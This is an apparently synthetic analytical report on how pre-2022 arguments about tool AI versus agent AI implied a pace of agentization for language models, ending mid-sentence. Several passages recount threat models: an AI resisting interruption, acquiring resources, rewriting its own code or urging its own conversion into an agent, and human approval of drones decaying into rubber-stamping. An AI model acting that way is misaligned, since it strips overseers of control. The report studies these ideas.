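# What pace of change from AI tools to AI agents the arguments made before 2022 implied

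## Tools, agents, services and how to measure the pace of change

Tool AI is software that computes an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides whether to act on it. Agent AI carries out the actions it selects, without a person executing each one. Between 2011 and 2021 a small group of writers, most of them worried about the risks of very capable AI, argued over which of these forms advanced AI would take. Nobody had built the machines they were arguing about, and hardly any of them dated their forecasts. Language models are now a test case. Most people first used them as tools, to answer questions and draft text, and then began to let them act, a change called agentization. Comparing how fast each argument implied this change would happen with how fast it did happen requires defining the terms first.

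### Route advice, a self-driving car and a parcel

Driving directions have been the standard example of a tool AI since the debate began. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and investor, discussed the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of AI. In the edited record of their exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky pictured a very capable AI that would work like Google Maps. The user states a goal, the software returns instructions and shows where they lead, and the user adds a constraint and asks again. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps does not drive the car unless someone connects the car to it.

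A year later he turned the picture into a pair of definitions, in the part of an essay that a forum reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). Both kinds of system begin with the same calculation. Given a data set D, the software finds the action A that scores highest on some parameter P:

A* = argmax P(A, D), taken over all the actions A that the software considers.

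For directions, D is the map and the traffic, A is a route, and P might be a short journey time. A tool then summarises the result for the user, including the best action (A*), its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that score well, whereas an agent executes A*. Only this second step differs, so a self-driving car that takes its passenger to the station is an agent, even if it computed the same route that a phone would have displayed.

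The distinction between tools and agents is not always clear. Karnofsky still counted a system as a tool if it took some simple actions that its makers had judged safe in advance, such as sending queries to a Google service to collect more data. He also thought people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable.

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead described advanced AI as a growing collection of services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). The reference entry *AI Services (CAIS)* on the forum LessWrong defines an AI service as delivering bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A driverless van provides such a service if it takes one parcel from a depot to one address by six o'clock, on one battery charge, and then stops. The van is also an agent in Karnofsky's sense, because it does its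 own driving. Drexler accepted that a system could be both. He counted agents among the possible products of AI development, and he described the planning, perception and guidance inside a self-driving car as services to the rest of the vehicle.

An open-ended agent, unlike a service, is a single system that pursues a broad goal over a long or unlimited period. For example, the owner of the delivery company might tell an AI to make the business grow, set no end date, and let it decide whether to add vans, lower prices or buy a rival. Karnofsky's distinction depends on who executes the action, while Drexler's depends on whether the task is bounded, so someone who forecast agents and someone who forecast services could both cite the van as evidence that they were right.

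### What makes a language model an agent

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Software runs the model repeatedly, adding each prediction to the text so far, to produce sentences, answers and computer code. Used this way, the model is a tool in the strictest sense, because it only produces text, and nothing else happens until a person acts on it.

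A language-model agent combines a model, a loop and tools, and the model chooses its own next step. To build one, a programmer writes a program that gives the model a goal and a list of permitted commands, such as opening a web page or running an instruction on the command line. The model writes a command, and the program executes it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit. A chatbot asked for the fastest way to the airport writes directions, while the same model in this loop can check the traffic, compare fares and order the taxi.

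Tallinn had described something close to this in 2011. He imagined a "trivial 'master' program" with a measurable goal that repeatedly queries a predictor for the best next move, to warn how little it takes to turn a harmless predictor into something that acts. But a loop around a weak model accomplishes almost nothing, and people may choose not to use a loop around a strong one.

### Five measures of pace

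In April 2023 a participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* asked whether eleven years of evidence had settled the dispute. One person replied that AI development was by default heading towards the kind of agents the Singularity Institute had feared. Another called the systems of the day "extremely non-agentic" and was tempted to declare a draw. A later commenter attributed the disagreement to expectations, since such systems had agency relative to a rock but far less than one would expect of an AI that can pass the entrance test for law school. Some participants were judging the direction of AI development while others were judging its current state, and they had not agreed on what to measure.

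At least five things could be counted.

| Measure | What it tracks | In the driving example |
|---|---|---|
| First connection | Time until someone lets a capable model act in a loop | The day someone first wires the route planner to the steering |
| Competence | Length of the tasks that agents complete, and how reliably | How long a trip the car manages, and how often it arrives |
| Delegation | How much runs without a person approving each step | Whether the passenger confirms every turn or goes to sleep |
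| Spread | How many people and firms use agents | The share of all trips made in such cars |
| Scope | Bounded tasks or open-ended goals | One parcel by six o'clock, or the whole company |

First connection requires one curious person with a free afternoon, so the lag can be tiny even when the resulting agent is useless.

Measuring competence takes two numbers, the length of the task and the success rate. The usual measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, most often 50 percent. A long horizon at 50 percent is of little use to a firm that cannot tolerate failure on half its orders. The choice of task also matters. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, thought tools very effective for finding a route between two towns and agents much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments.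 Testing agents only on route-finding would therefore show little reason to use them.

Delegation concerns the human in the loop, who must approve or carry out steps before they take effect. Users may insist on approving every step an excellent agent takes, or accept a poor agent's work with little review, so delegation can lag behind competence or run ahead of it. Since Karnofsky expected people to lift review one step at a time, it makes more sense to treat delegation as a matter of degree than to look for the day a tool became an agent.

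Spread is the easiest of the five measures to count, but it is also the easiest to miscount, because the total depends on what survey respondents may call an agent. Scope differs from the other four because agentization could be complete by all of them without ever extending to open-ended goals. For example, if driverless vans delivered every parcel in a city with nobody watching, parcel delivery there would score as high as possible on spread and delegation, but the vans would still be performing bounded services.

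Most arguments bear on only one or two of these measures. A claim that a tool is easy to convert into an agent concerns first connection. A claim that customers prefer agents concerns spread and delegation, but only once the agents work. Whether agentization was faster or slower than an author implied depends on the measure, so a comparison that doesn't name one is incomplete.

### Two starting points

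Measuring a lag also requires a start date, and two are reasonable. In June 2020 OpenAI opened an interface that let outside developers call its language model GPT-3 from their own programs. In November 2022, 29 months later, it released ChatGPT, and within months very large numbers of people were using a language model as an everyday tool.

The April 2023 thread shows how that gap affects a judgement of pace. One participant remarked that even where a laboratory declines to give its model the means to act, people on the internet will do it themselves, "and quickly, too". The remark came a little over four months after ChatGPT was released and two years and ten months after the GPT-3 interface was, so an agent built that spring could count as either an almost immediate response or a rather slow one. Anything that happened in 2021 has a negative lag if measured from ChatGPT.

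The earlier date is the natural choice for first connection, because that is when an outsider could first write a loop around a broadly capable model without owning one. The later date is fairer for spread and delegation, because many people must be using the tools before many can move from tools to agents. Some forecasts need neither date. If a writer argued only that people will hand over control once a system is reliable, the relevant lag runs from when the system becomes reliable to when people hand over control, regardless of when it first appeared.

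### Finding a pace in texts without dates

The older writings contain four kinds of statement that can be used to work out a pace of change. The most direct kind, which is rare, describes a lag between tools and agents. For example, a contributor to the thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* suggested that almost all powerful AIs built "in the near future" would be tool-style systems, but conceded that the claim became less credible the more exactly one specified the distinction. Even this forecast gives no number of years.

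A writer can also predict the order of events. Drexler expected advanced machine learning to arrive before advanced agents, which would be correct whether the gap was six months or fifty years. Other predictions are conditional, in the form "once X, then Y". In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (first published in 2016), the independent essayist Gwern Branwen expected people to prefer agents to tools "unless they're considerably worse". Conditions are useful because they identify which two measures to compare, here how competent agents are and how widely they are used.

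Gwern's account of "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team, comes closest to giving a number for the pace of change. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but they handed over more of the play through the late 1990s and early 2000s, and by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own errors. The human player went from being a partner to being a liability in roughly a decade. Applying that figure to language models requires assuming that they would develop at the same pace as chess programs, and nothing in the chess record supports that assumption.

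This report uses three grades for how firmly a text supports a claim about timing. A claim is *entailed* if accepting the argument and denying the claim would be a contradiction. It is *suggested* if the argument makes it more likely but a reader could still accept the argument and reject the claim. The text is *silent* if its argument fits a fast change and a slow one equally well.

In a short 2012 comment on Karnofsky's essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described building programs that answer a question and, once they do so reliably, giving them the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator called the step from question-answerer to tool to agent a natural progression in process automation. This entails that, in such work, people delegate to a program after it proves reliable. It also suggests that the gap is short, since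 the comment gives no reason to wait once the program is reliable. However, the administrator admitted to having learned the craft through "long experience and many errors", which would lengthen the gap for a beginner. The administrator did not say when a general-purpose AI would become reliable enough to act this way.

Readers in 2026 know what happened, which makes vague sentences look prophetic. One check is to imagine a very different record, with agents everywhere by 2021 or none before 2040, and ask whether the text would fit it just as well. If it would, the text is graded silent, however apt its wording now seems. The person who opened the 2023 thread read Karnofsky's view that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI as a fairly concrete prediction. A participant who reread the essay found a narrower claim, that advanced AI need not be an agent, and thought the record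 so far supported it. Whether Karnofsky was wrong depends largely on which reading is correct.

Karnofsky and Drexler had in mind systems with general or superhuman abilities. Applying their claims to the chatbots of 2022 is the reader's own inference, and what their arguments entail for those more capable systems is often only suggested for chatbots. Gwern kept editing his essay after he first published it. It now includes a remark on how well GPT-3 can imitate agents, which he cannot have written before 2020, so the original publication date does not apply to every sentence.

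The main texts span less than eight years. Karnofsky's talk with Tallinn was in May 2011, and his essay followed in May 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, answered that year with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Drexler's at Oxford, followed his earlier post with *Tools want to become agents* in July 2014. Gwern's essay dates from 2016. Between December 2016 and November 2018, Drexler circulated the documents that make up his report. The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo published their responses to it on 8 and 12 January 2019, seventeen months before OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers.

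## Karnofsky's case for tools as the default, and the first replies

Karnofsky took up the question because people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. The institute worked on how to give a very powerful AI goals that people could live with, which matters mainly if such an AI acts on goals of its own. Karnofsky doubted that the first artificial general intelligence (a computer that at least matches people in all kinds of intellectual work) would act on its own goals. He argued the point with Tallinn in a phone call on 10 May 2011 and in emails that ran until 24 June, collected in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), and put it to a wider audience a year later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was not trying to forecast a pace of change in either text, but his claims about what people would build first and what would stop them from going further bear on how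 long the tool stage should last.

### A program that ends in a report

On 18 May 2011 Karnofsky wrote out his Google Maps comparison as a short program. Simplified, it runs as follows:

```
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = utility(outcome)
    if score is the best so far, keep this action
report(the action kept)
```

If the user asks for the quickest toll-free route to the airport, the software first turns the request into a rule for scoring outcomes, which is the utility function. It then predicts what would happen on each route in turn, scores the prediction and keeps the route with the highest score. The last line breaks that route into parts and displays the expected result of each.

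Karnofsky argued that only the program's prediction line requires abilities that neither people nor computers had in 2011. Even that line is a calculation on a fixed set of data, and nothing in the program gathers more data, takes over other machines or rewrites the code. Tallinn distrusted that line and called it a rug under which one could sweep every problem, because a predictor good enough to count as general intelligence might have side effects that nobody had thought to rule out.

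To turn this program into an agent, a programmer replaces "report" in the last line with "execute". Karnofsky based the argument of his 2012 essay on that replacement. He thought that in most or all modern software, programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows it, and so could have the program report its result instead of acting on it. One of his examples was Watson, the IBM system that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Watson spoke its answers on the show, but its makers could just as easily have had it list its top candidates with a score beside each. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before executing any of them, in which case a general AI could run as a tool too. He allowed for exceptions, such as a copy of a human brain that its makers did not understand. But those makers could not write in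 a carefully chosen set of goals either, so the exception did not help the Singularity Institute's case.

Karnofsky based his claim that tools should be the default picture of general AI on this separability and on the history of software. Nearly all software up to 2012 could run as a tool and, in his view, usually did. Software also kept surpassing people in new domains. He expected software that surpassed people in every domain to work the same way, and he left it to others to explain why general AI had to work differently.

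A sudden breakthrough would not change this. Karnofsky told Tallinn that computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight by running procedures people already understood, faster and more reliably, and that prediction might improve in the same way. On this view, a machine's answers could go from poor to superhuman in a week and the machine could still remain a tool indefinitely, so a fast rise in ability does not by itself shorten the time before people let it act.

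### How long the tool stage should last

Karnofsky did predict the order of events. In the phone call he said he expected a team of people and computers to surpass human ability in any given domain before a computer did so alone. He later added that many revolutionary narrow systems, each good at one kind of work, would probably come before general AI, even if general AI came within 20 years. Tallinn put at least a 10 percent chance on general AI arriving within that time, by 2031, and Karnofsky did not find the estimate unreasonable. They argued much more about the order of events and human behaviour than about dates.

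This order implies a period in which tools are already very useful and agents working alone are not yet better. Karnofsky never said how long it would last, but he did name two obstacles that would keep people from ending it early. He wrote on 15 May that connecting Google Maps to a car is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

Eleven days later, Karnofsky largely conceded that turning a tool into an agent would not be difficult. Tallinn had asked whether it would be rather trivial to add a main loop that used the predictor to pursue a goal. "Probably though not definitely," Karnofsky answered. He still doubted how much the loop could achieve, since a program that can only send data over the internet might accomplish less than a well-funded person with a body. On the five measures of pace, he had nearly conceded a short lag to first connection but kept his doubts about competence.

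The remaining factor was desire. On 22 June he wrote that software behaves as a tool until people decide to connect it to something that acts, and that they don't do so until they are very confident it is safe. This is the closest he came to giving a rate. On this view, the tool stage lasts until people are confident enough, which might take an afternoon for a program that sorts files and decades for one that runs a power station.

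In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky expected this confidence to grow through experiments, one domain at a time, with people removing review step by step. He also thought tool mode could help people learn from experiments how to build a safe agent, so he did not rule out agents. He expected tools first, then tests, then perhaps agents, but gave no dates or durations.

The assumption about reasonable people is the weak point. Some of Karnofsky's critics had told him that developers would build agents to gain power ahead of rival teams. He did not deny that some might, but he wrote that they would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the right response was security measures to stop them. That may be a good answer to what the Singularity Institute should do, but it is a much weaker guide to pace, because a forecast has to include greedy and careless developers.

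Karnofsky gave a better answer in the emails, arguing that even a greedy owner would prefer a tool. The owner of the first general AI could ask it for weapon designs and take control of the world without letting it act on its own, and could be confident of at least a week's lead over everyone else. But this works only if a week's lead is enough to win. Tallinn described several groups with comparable systems, each under pressure to make its own the most powerful. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it very unlikely that several reckless owners would hold such systems at once, because the first would probably win. If rivals stay level for years, they have no reason under his argument to keep their systems as tools.

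### Tallinn's loop and the cost of waiting

Tallinn regarded a powerful tool as inherently unstable because someone would connect it, deliberately or through a bug, to the short "master" program he had described. The program could then ask the predictor for improvements to its own code and install them, or it could do something irreversible. His example was a program that repeatedly asks which data to send to the internet in order to lower the oxygen content of the atmosphere.

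He borrowed three categories from a book that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was then writing. An oracle answers questions, a genie fulfils wishes, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Karnofsky accepted that his imagined system was a form of oracle, and Tallinn thought adding the same loop would turn it into a genie or a sovereign. If so, open-ended agents need the same engineering as bounded ones and differ only in their goal.

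Tallinn also pointed out that a tool is idle while it waits for its user, and that competing groups would try to cut that time. Other writers later developed this into a full economic argument. The faster the machine, the more output is lost while it waits. Suppose a system needs one minute to plan and then waits an hour for someone to approve the plan. Making the system ten times faster saves less than a minute, while cutting the approval to six minutes saves 54. A developer who wants more output from such a system will eventually consider shortening the approval step.

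He expected AI developers to feel this early on. Software teams always want more programming talent, so he found it plausible that they would put a half-finished general AI to work on its own development, much as programmers use a compiler to compile its own source code. Karnofsky partly agreed. He wrote that he would bet on teams asking the system for improvements and considering them, or building specialised programs that ran repeated loops to improve one part of the process. He did not expect them to give the system an open-ended task with full authority to intervene in the world.

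On 24 June Tallinn said he understood Karnofsky to be at least 99 percent sure that the first general AI would be a tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10 percent, and probably below 1 percent after further evidence. Karnofsky replied that this was close enough to his intuitions, though not exactly his position. He thought it even more likely that narrow AI would make the debate moot, or that their framework was wrong.

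Karnofsky thought the disagreement came mostly from philosophy and from intuitions about how people would use a given sort of AI, and much less from computer science. That seems true of the question of pace too. Tallinn gave good reasons to think that a tool could become an agent at any moment, but the timing depends on how many people want to make the change, which he did not estimate.

Some readers of the 2012 essay made bolder claims about timing. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one commenter listed automatic cars, trading algorithms, autopilots and guided missiles and concluded, "Tools won't remain mere tools for long." Another reasoned that the technology for a general tool would also be the technology for a general agent, and that demand for agents would be no lower than it already was, which implies a technical lag close to zero. A third compared agents to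 the atomic bomb, which people built once they knew they could. Somebody objected that no country was known to have built a cobalt bomb, but added that such weapons need massive infrastructure and political will, while an agent AI should need only the knowledge of how to build one, once computers are powerful enough. This difference matters most for first connection, which can happen without the agreement of a government or even a company.

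### Yudkowsky on software that never asks

Yudkowsky's 2012 reply was mostly about whether tools are as safe as they sound, but several of his arguments bear on how long people would keep using them. He offered counterexamples to the claim that software naturally makes suggestions to people. Computers reallocate their memory without asking permission, and cars adjust their fuel mix without consulting the driver. Factory robots do the work themselves instead of guiding a worker's movements with lights on a bracelet. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people overestimate how much software advises them because they notice the part that communicates with them.

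He explained the pattern by saying that human advice is usually too expensive or adds too little. Programmers who do build in human help do so mainly because the machine cannot yet do something that a person can, as when a mathematician suggests a route to a proof and the program follows it.

This is good evidence against Karnofsky's description of existing software, but weaker evidence about general AI. Programs that manage memory or fuel do one narrow thing, and engineers test them before release, as one would expect from Karnofsky's rule about confidence. Trading programs are harder for him to explain. A programmer could make one display its orders for a trader to place, so the two steps are separable in Karnofsky's sense, but the price would move before the trader finished reading. He had shown that software can run as a tool, but for some work the tool version is almost useless.

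The two men also assumed different thresholds for letting a machine act. Karnofsky assumed people would wait until they were very confident the system was safe, while Yudkowsky's threshold was the point where their own contribution was worth less than it cost, which may come much earlier. Suppose a reviewer costs 30 dollars an hour and catches mistakes worth 20 dollars in that time. A firm following Yudkowsky's rule would remove the reviewer while the program was still making mistakes, but under Karnofsky's rule the reviewer would stay until the mistakes were rare or harmless.

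Yudkowsky also questioned how much people could learn from the reporting step. If Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein will fold as predicted. He drew a conclusion about safety from this, but it also matters for delegation. Someone who approves plans without being able to check them has in effect handed over the decision, so people could go from using a tool to relying on an agent without anyone changing the program's final step.

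His remarks suggest that the technical gap between tools and agents is small. Both need a model of the world and a way of searching for good plans, and he expected them to differ much less inside than outside. He also argued that strong tools would have to do more than calculate, using the Rubik's Cube as an example. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A system that improved on such results would have to do original research and write its own code, which looks much like what an agent does.

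Karnofsky answered in the comments that developers of ordinary software had faced these difficulties many times. They built displays that people could understand and improved the program after each trial, which he thought was both safer and faster than proving a program safe before running it. Yudkowsky replied that the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest for film recommendations blended 107 algorithms, and that it would be hard to work out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky's claim about speed compared tools only with agents whose makers had first proved them safe. An agent launched without any proof could be faster than either.

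### The change of mind in 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky had become an advocate of work on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a post dated 6 September, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction was a strong candidate for why experts seemed unconcerned. He gave the technical part of his new view in a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which the post summarises. He now thought reinforcement learning might make it "much easier and faster" to build an effective agent than an effective tool.

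In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards that depend on the results, and adjusts itself to make the better-rewarded actions more likely. Karnofsky did not explain why this should favour agents, but one possible reason is that the program acts throughout its training and ends up with a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. That rule need not contain a list of options with a forecast for each, so a developer who wants a tool may have to build the explanation separately. Karnofsky did say that reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains large neural networks, both make it extremely hard to see why a program does what it does. His 2012 picture of a tool depended on users being able to see this.

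In 2011 Karnofsky considered learning by trial and error and dismissed it as a route to general AI. He told Tallinn that it could work for chess, because programmers know the rules and can simulate the game perfectly, but that learning general intelligence this way seemed to require a perfect simulation of the entire real world. As he understood the history, even superhuman chess programs had come mostly from people writing the right algorithm. In the 2016 document he said that he had thought it possible but unlikely that agents were easier to build, and that the excitement around the new methods had changed his mind.

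Karnofsky's change of view was later influential, but he reported no experiment comparing tools with agents. He relied mostly on what he had seen of AI researchers' arguments. In 2012 he had guessed that they ignored the Singularity Institute because they had strong counterarguments, probably related to the tool-agent distinction. But when researchers discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he wrote in the longer document, he saw none of them argue along those lines. He said only that he saw a greater risk than before that the tool approach would prove infeasible.

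Even with the hedge, the expected order changes. In the 2012 argument, the useful tool came first, and the wait for an agent depended on human caution. If agents are quicker to build, a capable agent may exist before an equally capable tool, and the wait could be zero or negative however cautious people are. People who wanted advice and no action would then have to restrain an agent or put extra effort into building a tool later.

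### The pace each view predicted for 2022 to 2026

All four positions concern general AI, so for language models most of the grades can be no higher than "suggested".

| Measure | Karnofsky in 2012 | Tallinn in 2011 | Yudkowsky in 2012 | Karnofsky in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First connection | Slow among careful developers (suggested) | Almost immediate (suggested) | Short lag (suggested) | No lag if reinforcement learning produces the system (suggested) |
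| Competence | Human-computer teams surpass people before agents alone do (entailed); length of the gap (silent) | Silent | Silent | Agents improve faster than tools (suggested) |
| Delegation | Gradual, domain by domain, after tests (suggested) | Fast where rivals compete (suggested) | Fast once human checks stop paying for themselves (suggested) | Silent |
| Spread | Tools remain the usual form (suggested) | Silent | Agents common, often unnoticed (suggested) | Silent |
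| Scope | Bounded tasks (suggested) | Open-ended agents soon after bounded ones (suggested) | Silent | Silent |

The implied claim about teams is firm because Karnofsky applied it to any domain of intelligence, including the work that language models do. It would be wrong if, in any year, a computer alone surpassed people at some kind of work before any team of people and computers did.

Karnofsky's 2012 views fit an uneven change from 2022 to 2026, in which developers test models as tools and remove approval requirements one at a time. By 2026, agents would work unattended on bounded tasks in a few well-tested areas, while people would still approve most steps elsewhere. A fast change would not count against his views if the models had quickly proved reliable, but it would if developers gave broad authority to models they knew made serious mistakes.

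Tallinn would have expected this. Putting GPT-3 in a loop takes little work, so his argument suggests that the first such agents should have appeared within months of June 2020, a prediction that early experiments with these loops tested. Competing firms should then have cut approvals before they had good reason to trust their systems, and throughout the period they should have delegated more than the systems' reliability justified. His argument doesn't predict how much these agents would accomplish, since a loop adds little to a weak predictor.

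Yudkowsky's argument implied that people would delegate tasks to AI soon after it became competent at them. They would stop reviewing its work first where mistakes did little harm or the work moved too fast for a person to follow, and would stay involved longest where the models still needed their help. He gave no reason to expect this in a particular year.

Karnofsky's 2016 position depends on how developers train the models. GPT-3 learned by predicting text, so it resembled the prediction line in his 2011 program more than an agent trained by reward, and the 2016 position does not settle how long such a model should stay a tool. It does suggest that once developers began to train language models on whether they had completed multi-step tasks, agents should have improved faster than the tools they came from.

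## The argument that competition turns tools into agents

Tallinn guessed in 2011 that rival teams would not leave a fast machine idle while it waited for its user. Two Oxford researchers criticised the idea of tool AI in 2014, on grounds that had little to do with markets. In 2016, Gwern developed Tallinn's guess into a full argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He claimed that people will replace tools with agents because agents get more done, and that agents will end up more intelligent than tools. The first claim concerns markets and the second concerns machine learning, and they have different implications for the pace of change.

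### Bostrom and Armstrong on the limits of tools

In passages of *Superintelligence* (2014) that Gwern quotes, Nick Bostrom argued that no amount of ordinary software could remove the need for general AI. A modern economy contains so many kinds of task that nobody could write a program for each, and some tasks would change before the programmers finished. A tool that could stand in for general AI would have to find solutions by itself. The programmer would state what counts as success, and the software would search for anything that qualified. Bostrom worried that a good enough search would start by planning the search, and that the plan might include acquiring more computers or stopping people from interrupting it. He thought it better to build an agent on purpose, because programmers could then see more easily what determined its output.

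On timing, Bostrom said only that he expected such plans to appear once the software's abilities "reach a sufficiently high level". He also singled out software development as a task that would bring enormous practical advantages to anyone who automated it, which suggests that people would try agents there early.

Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan will almost always be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". This is because the resources the person controls include the AI itself, which is clever and never tires. The plan also gets better as the AI gets smarter. If a charity asked for the cheapest way to deliver vaccines, for example, the tool might propose that the charity let the software book the lorries. A less open plan could lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so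 closely, that it was effectively an agent.

One reader asked Armstrong whether he expected the change to come a little with each generation of tools, after one particular invention, or through a sudden breakthrough. Armstrong replied that he did not need to answer this to make his point. He also accepted that he had shown the effect only in a toy setting, and that working out how far it generalised would be a much longer project. His argument gives a tool's owner a reason to turn it into an agent, but the owner still has to agree, so the argument doesn't imply when this would happen. Another commenter described a more ordinary route, in which people repeatedly give a tool slightly more freedom and each step looks sensible at the time. Gwern's economic argument explains why the steps would look sensible.

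### Which parts of Gwern's essay predate 2022

Gwern's essay has other later additions besides the remark on GPT-3. A footnote on YouTube's recommendation system quotes a talk from May 2019, a remark on Pentagon policy papers refers to the same year, and a comment on GPT-4 must be later still. These passages add examples, but neither of his arguments depends on them.

Other writing dates the economic argument to well before ChatGPT. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Gwern's 2016 essay and Bostrom for the worry that the incentives to give a specialised tool more general abilities will be too strong, especially when several organisations compete. The review does not repeat Gwern's phrase that people will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", so the date of that wording is less certain than the date of the argument. Any estimate of pace depends heavily on the wording.

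### What it costs to keep a person in the loop

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole system. Suppose a job takes one unit of time. A person accounts for a share h of it and a machine for the rest. If the machine becomes s times faster, the job takes h + (1 − h)/s, so

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

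As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/h. Gwern's example is a program for high-frequency trading, which buys and sells within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay, speeding up the rest can never make the program more than twice as fast. The table gives the speed-up for h = 0.5.

| Machine becomes | Whole job, person kept | Whole job, person removed | Gain from removing the person |
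|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 1× | 2× | 2 times |
| 2 times faster | 1.33× | 4× | 3 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.82× | 20× | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.98× | 200× | 101 times |

In general, removing the person multiplies speed by 1 + sh/(1 − h), which rises linearly with s. The faster the machine gets, the more speed a firm gives up by keeping the person. Gwern concludes that at some point a firm may accept a replacement that is worse than the person in many respects if it is much cheaper or faster.

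The argument has a gap, because Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, while many businesses care about how many jobs they finish. An insurer with a slow human check can hire ten people to check ten claims at once. The insurer pays their wages, but they no longer hold up the machine. The law matters most where delay loses money, as in trading, and much less where the work can wait a few hours.

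The speed argument also explains little about language models, because it applied to them from the start. In June 2020, GPT-3 could already write a paragraph in seconds, and a careful reader needed longer to check it. Speed alone was therefore a reason to remove the reader. If people kept the reader, the quality of the paragraph more likely explains why.

Gwern adds that people get worse at checking machines' work as the machines improve. Someone who has followed GPS directions for years may no longer notice when they are wrong. A firm that keeps a reviewer for safety may find that the reviewer catches fewer mistakes each year, which makes the position harder to justify even if the machine has stopped improving.

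He also argues that people want results rather than advice. Someone trading shares over microseconds wants the money, not excellent advice on which share to own, and someone who asks for directions wants to arrive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the photo and stock-market examples from Gwern's list almost word for word and calls the economic incentives "inexorable". The argument is persuasive about the direction of change, but people can want a result without trusting a machine to deliver it, and most of the uncertainty about pace comes from not knowing how soon they will.

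### Trading, chess, drones and airliners

Gwern illustrates the economic argument with cases where machines had already taken over people's work. Each case suggests a lag, and the lags differ enormously.

Competition removes people from decisions fastest in trading, where a firm that waits for a person to approve each order misses the price. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour. Gwern thought it unsurprising that people were slow to step in, since no firm in that business could stay profitable with many humans in the loop. Firms delegated to software despite this risk because being slow was certain to lose them money, while a disaster was only possible.

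Chess took longer, and how long depends on the end point chosen. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Ten years later, by Gwern's dating, the human partner in an advanced-chess team was losing games through slips as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A commenter in *AI agents may not be radically superior to combinations of humans* estimated that two decades passed between computers beating the best human and human help giving no advantage. Either way, people delegated most moves years before their own moves became useless. Afterwards, they still prepared the openings that their programs would play.

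In chess, people stayed useful as partners to machines for some years after a machine first beat the best human. If the lag in other work is counted from the same point, it had not begun for most jobs when ChatGPT appeared, and a lag as long as the one in chess would keep people useful as partners well past 2026. The handover should be slower in ordinary work than in chess, where every game ends with a clear result, players can easily test a new division of labour thousands of times, and no regulator is involved. But language models may improve faster than chess programs did in those years, which would shorten the lag.

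The US Air Force found it extremely hard to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that operational pressure was turning these overseers into "rubberstamps". He expected promises of human control to give way. The United States first fired missiles from a drone in combat in 2001. Two decades later, Gwern could point to reports that fully autonomous drones may have killed people in Libya and to softer official language in Washington. This gives his forecast some support, but the change was far from complete. The case also shows how human approval can become a formality while the rules still require it.

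Another of Gwern's examples, airlines, counts against reading his argument as a prediction of fast change. He noted that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents and doubted that a human pilot makes flying any safer on balance. Airlines have used autopilots since the 1930s and still put pilots in every cockpit. If he is right about safety, autopilots stopped being "considerably worse" than human pilots some time ago, and passengers, unions and regulators kept the pilots anyway.

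| Case | What put pressure on the human role | Lag the case suggests |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Delay loses the trade | Close to zero |
| Advanced chess | Human errors lose games | About ten years, or about twenty |
| Armed drones | Too few pilots | About twenty years, and still disputed |
| Airliners | Human error in the cockpit | More than eighty years, with pilots still aboard |

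Gwern accepted that unusual situations, legal regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though he thought the pressure to adopt them would always be there. The concession is sensible, but it makes the argument very hard to test. Gwern did not estimate how strong the pressure or the obstacles would be, so either a fast or a slow change would be consistent with his argument.

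### How reliable an agent has to be

"Considerably worse" is the only part of the argument that could be expressed as a number. The following model is this reference's own illustration, and Gwern proposes nothing similar. A task takes a person T hours by hand and cT hours with a tool, where c is less than 1. An agent does the task without help, and a person then spends rT hours reviewing the result. The agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person must spend cT hours doing the task with the tool and D hours repairing the damage.

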